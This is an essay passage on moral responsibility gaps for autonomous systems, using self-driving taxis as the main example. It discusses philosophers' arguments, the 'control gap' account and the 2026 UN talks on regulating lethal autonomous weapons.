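Daniel Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no special responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to machines and includes more than blaming adults for their free choices. People correct and restrict small children without considering them fully to blame. The taxi company could likewise retrain its software or take the cars off the road at dusk.

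Retraining the software after it causes harm does not require a supervisor, but somebody must be able to change the system, so this response would not work for a program that nobody can recall. It may not satisfy the victim's family either, since they could reasonably see retraining as a repair, and people repair machines without holding them responsible.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who worry about these gaps when they occur and why they matter. Unpredictability alone cannot be enough to create a gap, and Königs thinks that believers in the gap have not said clearly what else it takes. He also tries to answer two worries, that gaps will have bad consequences and that using weapons for which nobody is responsible breaks the rules of just conduct in war.

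Strict liability removes much of the worry about consequences, at least for companies. If the taxi company has to pay $2 million for each death, a fix that prevents one death a year is worth up to $2 million a year to it, even if nobody would have been to blame. An engineer who pays nothing has less reason to speak up about a fault, but her employer has a reason to reward her for doing so. These incentives don't depend on whether anyone is in the car.

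Danaher has also come to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option means failing someone, such as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. People cope with such choices by pretending there is a right answer, by making one person take responsibility, or by handing the choice to somebody else. All three have drawbacks, but handing the choice to a machine at least avoids burdening another person.

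The machine relieves people of a tragic choice only if nobody supervises it. A doctor who could overrule it before the ventilator goes to either patient still has to decide whether to do so. Somebody must also choose the machine's rule, but a committee that decides in advance to favour the patient with the better chance of survival doesn't have to choose between two patients in front of it. The argument doesn't help the cyclist's family, because no one faced a tragic choice about her.

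In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023), Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argue that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if she feels no distress about it. They argue that this gives people some reason to automate decisions with a high risk of wrongdoing, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Whether that reason favours having no safety driver depends on how good the drivers are. Suppose fleet A kills five people a year without safety drivers, and fully attentive drivers would prevent two of those deaths. Suppose also that a driver who fails to prevent one of those two is to blame for it.

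| Who is in the driver's seat | Deaths a year | Deaths for which a safety driver is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 |
| Drivers who always pay attention | 3 | 0 |
| Drivers who prevent one of the two | 4 | 1 |
| Drivers who prevent neither | 5 | 2 |

Removing the worst drivers causes no extra deaths and spares two people a year from being to blame for a death. Removing the middling ones spares one person from blame but leads to one more death, which almost nobody would think worthwhile. Being to blame for a death may be terrible, but the person who dies has lost more. The argument therefore applies best to supervisors who are no use, and it gives employers a further reason not to put people in jobs where they are bound to fail.

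### Too much risk instead of too little blame

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further than these sceptics. Since *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), they have argued that responsibility gaps cannot exist, and that people who worry about them have noticed a real problem but misdescribed it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out the argument in steps, which in slightly simplified form are these:

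1. A machine did something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
4. If there is a reason to blame someone, it must be possible to do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, which contradicts the second step.

The first two steps are their definition of a responsibility gap, so if the argument works, the idea of such a gap contradicts itself. The fourth step comes from the principle that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

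Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why responsibility gaps seem to exist. Sometimes a harm is only an accident, and blame isn't fitting. At other times, people overlook somebody who is indirectly to blame, such as a negligent engineer far from the scene. People also tend to ask how much blame a human would deserve for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think it makes more sense to compare machines with young children, who aren't to blame for what they do.

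In their view, the real problem is a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or ought at least to imitate. A drunk driver has one because alcohol has made him too dangerous to others. A sober driver who took due care but had an accident because the sun was in her eyes does not, since people accept the risk she posed. A machine likewise has a control gap when it exposes people to more risk than is acceptable for a machine of its kind.

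The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to prevent such gaps in responsibility. On this account, those who neglect the duty are directly to blame for the gap, even if nothing ever goes wrong, and indirectly to blame for any accident that results.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap:

- Turn the machine into an agent that can respond to moral reasons itself.
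- Enable operators to understand the machine and influence what it does.
- Add safety barriers, either to prevent harm or to limit it.
- Restrict the circumstances in which the machine runs, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Nobody knows how to do the first for a taxi. The second requires an operator, and an unsupervised machine has none while it acts. That leaves barriers and restrictions, and nobody can later add barriers to a system that can't be recalled.

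### Replies to the control gap

The argument that responsibility gaps are incoherent depends heavily on the fourth step. On John Gardner's view, which Kiener uses in his account of answerability, a reason that nobody can act on is still a reason to do the next best thing. A reason to blame someone for the cyclist's death might likewise remain as a reason to hold a public inquiry. The argument also leaves out the machine. If it were a moral agent, it could take the blame, and there would be no contradiction.

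A more modest definition, on which it only has to *seem* that someone should be responsible, also avoids the contradiction. Such gaps can certainly exist, just as a dry road can look wet. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that other definitions are useful and argue only against the claim that some responsibility is really missing. Danaher's retribution gap avoids the contradiction for a similar reason, since people can want retribution even when nobody is an appropriate target for it.

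The comparison with children doesn't fully rule out the comparison with adults. The taxi does a job that human drivers used to do, so it is natural for the family to ask what they would have been owed if a human driver had killed her. Nobody gives that job to a small child, and anyone who did would be to blame for any harm the child caused.

The control gap raises its own problem of how to decide what risk is acceptable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) took the theory to imply that a machine becomes admissible as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be higher, but don't say how much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a similar objection to Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels. They agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but think the hard part is saying what counts as reasonable care for a system whose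 behaviour emerges from learning and depends on many people.

Suppose fleet A's software has a defect that no available test could have found, and it makes the cars ten times as dangerous as anyone believed. The cars then expose people to far too much risk, so there seems to be a control gap, but nobody has neglected a duty. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say only that the makers are to blame "in principle", which leaves room for an excuse. If the makers have one, the family is again left with a death that should not have happened and nobody to blame for it.

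If a supervisor would have made the system safer, the control gap explains why people find an unsupervised accident worse. For example, if attentive safety drivers are affordable and would save two lives a year, a company that leaves the seats empty has a control gap and is to blame for those two deaths. But people would probably also feel differently about the first and last rows of the table, which have five deaths each and the same risk to the public. In the last row, two families have a driver to blame. Since the risk is the same, the difference in feeling must have another explanation, such as the wish for a culprit or the belief, false in this example, that a person in the seat must have been making the car safer.

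### Banning weapons that nobody controls

Some people conclude, as Sparrow did about weapons, that nobody should use unsupervised systems where they could do grave harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject Sparrow's conclusion because they think people can often reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Their theory still supports banning any system whose risk nobody can reduce to that level.

The two grounds for a ban can lead to different rules. A weapon that never attacks anyone it shouldn't has no control gap, but Sparrow's argument may still count against using it, since nobody chose the particular people it kills. A weapon that often mistakes buses for troop carriers would be far too dangerous to use, even if a general's promise to accept full responsibility settled who was responsible. On either view, the severity of the harm cannot be the only test, because self-driving taxis kill people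 too. But taxis may make everyone on the road safer, whereas soldiers gain nothing from the enemy's weapons.

The diplomatic talks about autonomous weapons have focused mostly on control. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The chair of its expert group, Robert in den Bosch, said in March 2026 that some states wanted new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps, because the laws of war put duties on states and individuals, not on machines (The Straits Times, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough.

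A draft from July 2026 would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that rule and add two more. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The other would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

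The expert group adopted a weaker text overnight on 4 September 2026. It affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These properties would help people limit a weapon before an attack and explain the attack afterwards.

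In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted with approval that an earlier draft had recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The day before the adoption, Armenia welcomed the fact that a revised draft still included human responsibility and a responsible human chain of command (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Presenting the adopted report a week later, in den Bosch said that it included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

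A rule that machines cannot take over responsibility excludes Sparrow's last candidate, the weapon itself, but it doesn't establish that any human is to blame for a particular death. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A state could accept the rule, keep a complete chain of command and still find after a wrongful attack that every officer had acted reasonably.

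The text also does not clearly require anyone to watch the weapon. Before the text was adopted, Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it understood the references to control and human judgment to create no new legal standard, not to demand constant direct control, and to allow a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has already authorised. On that reading, an officer can exercise the required control before launch and then lose contact with the weapon. Whether she is to blame for what it does would depend on the limits she set.

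The text is not binding, and the convention's review conference in November did not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Any member can block the result. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might then pursue a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.
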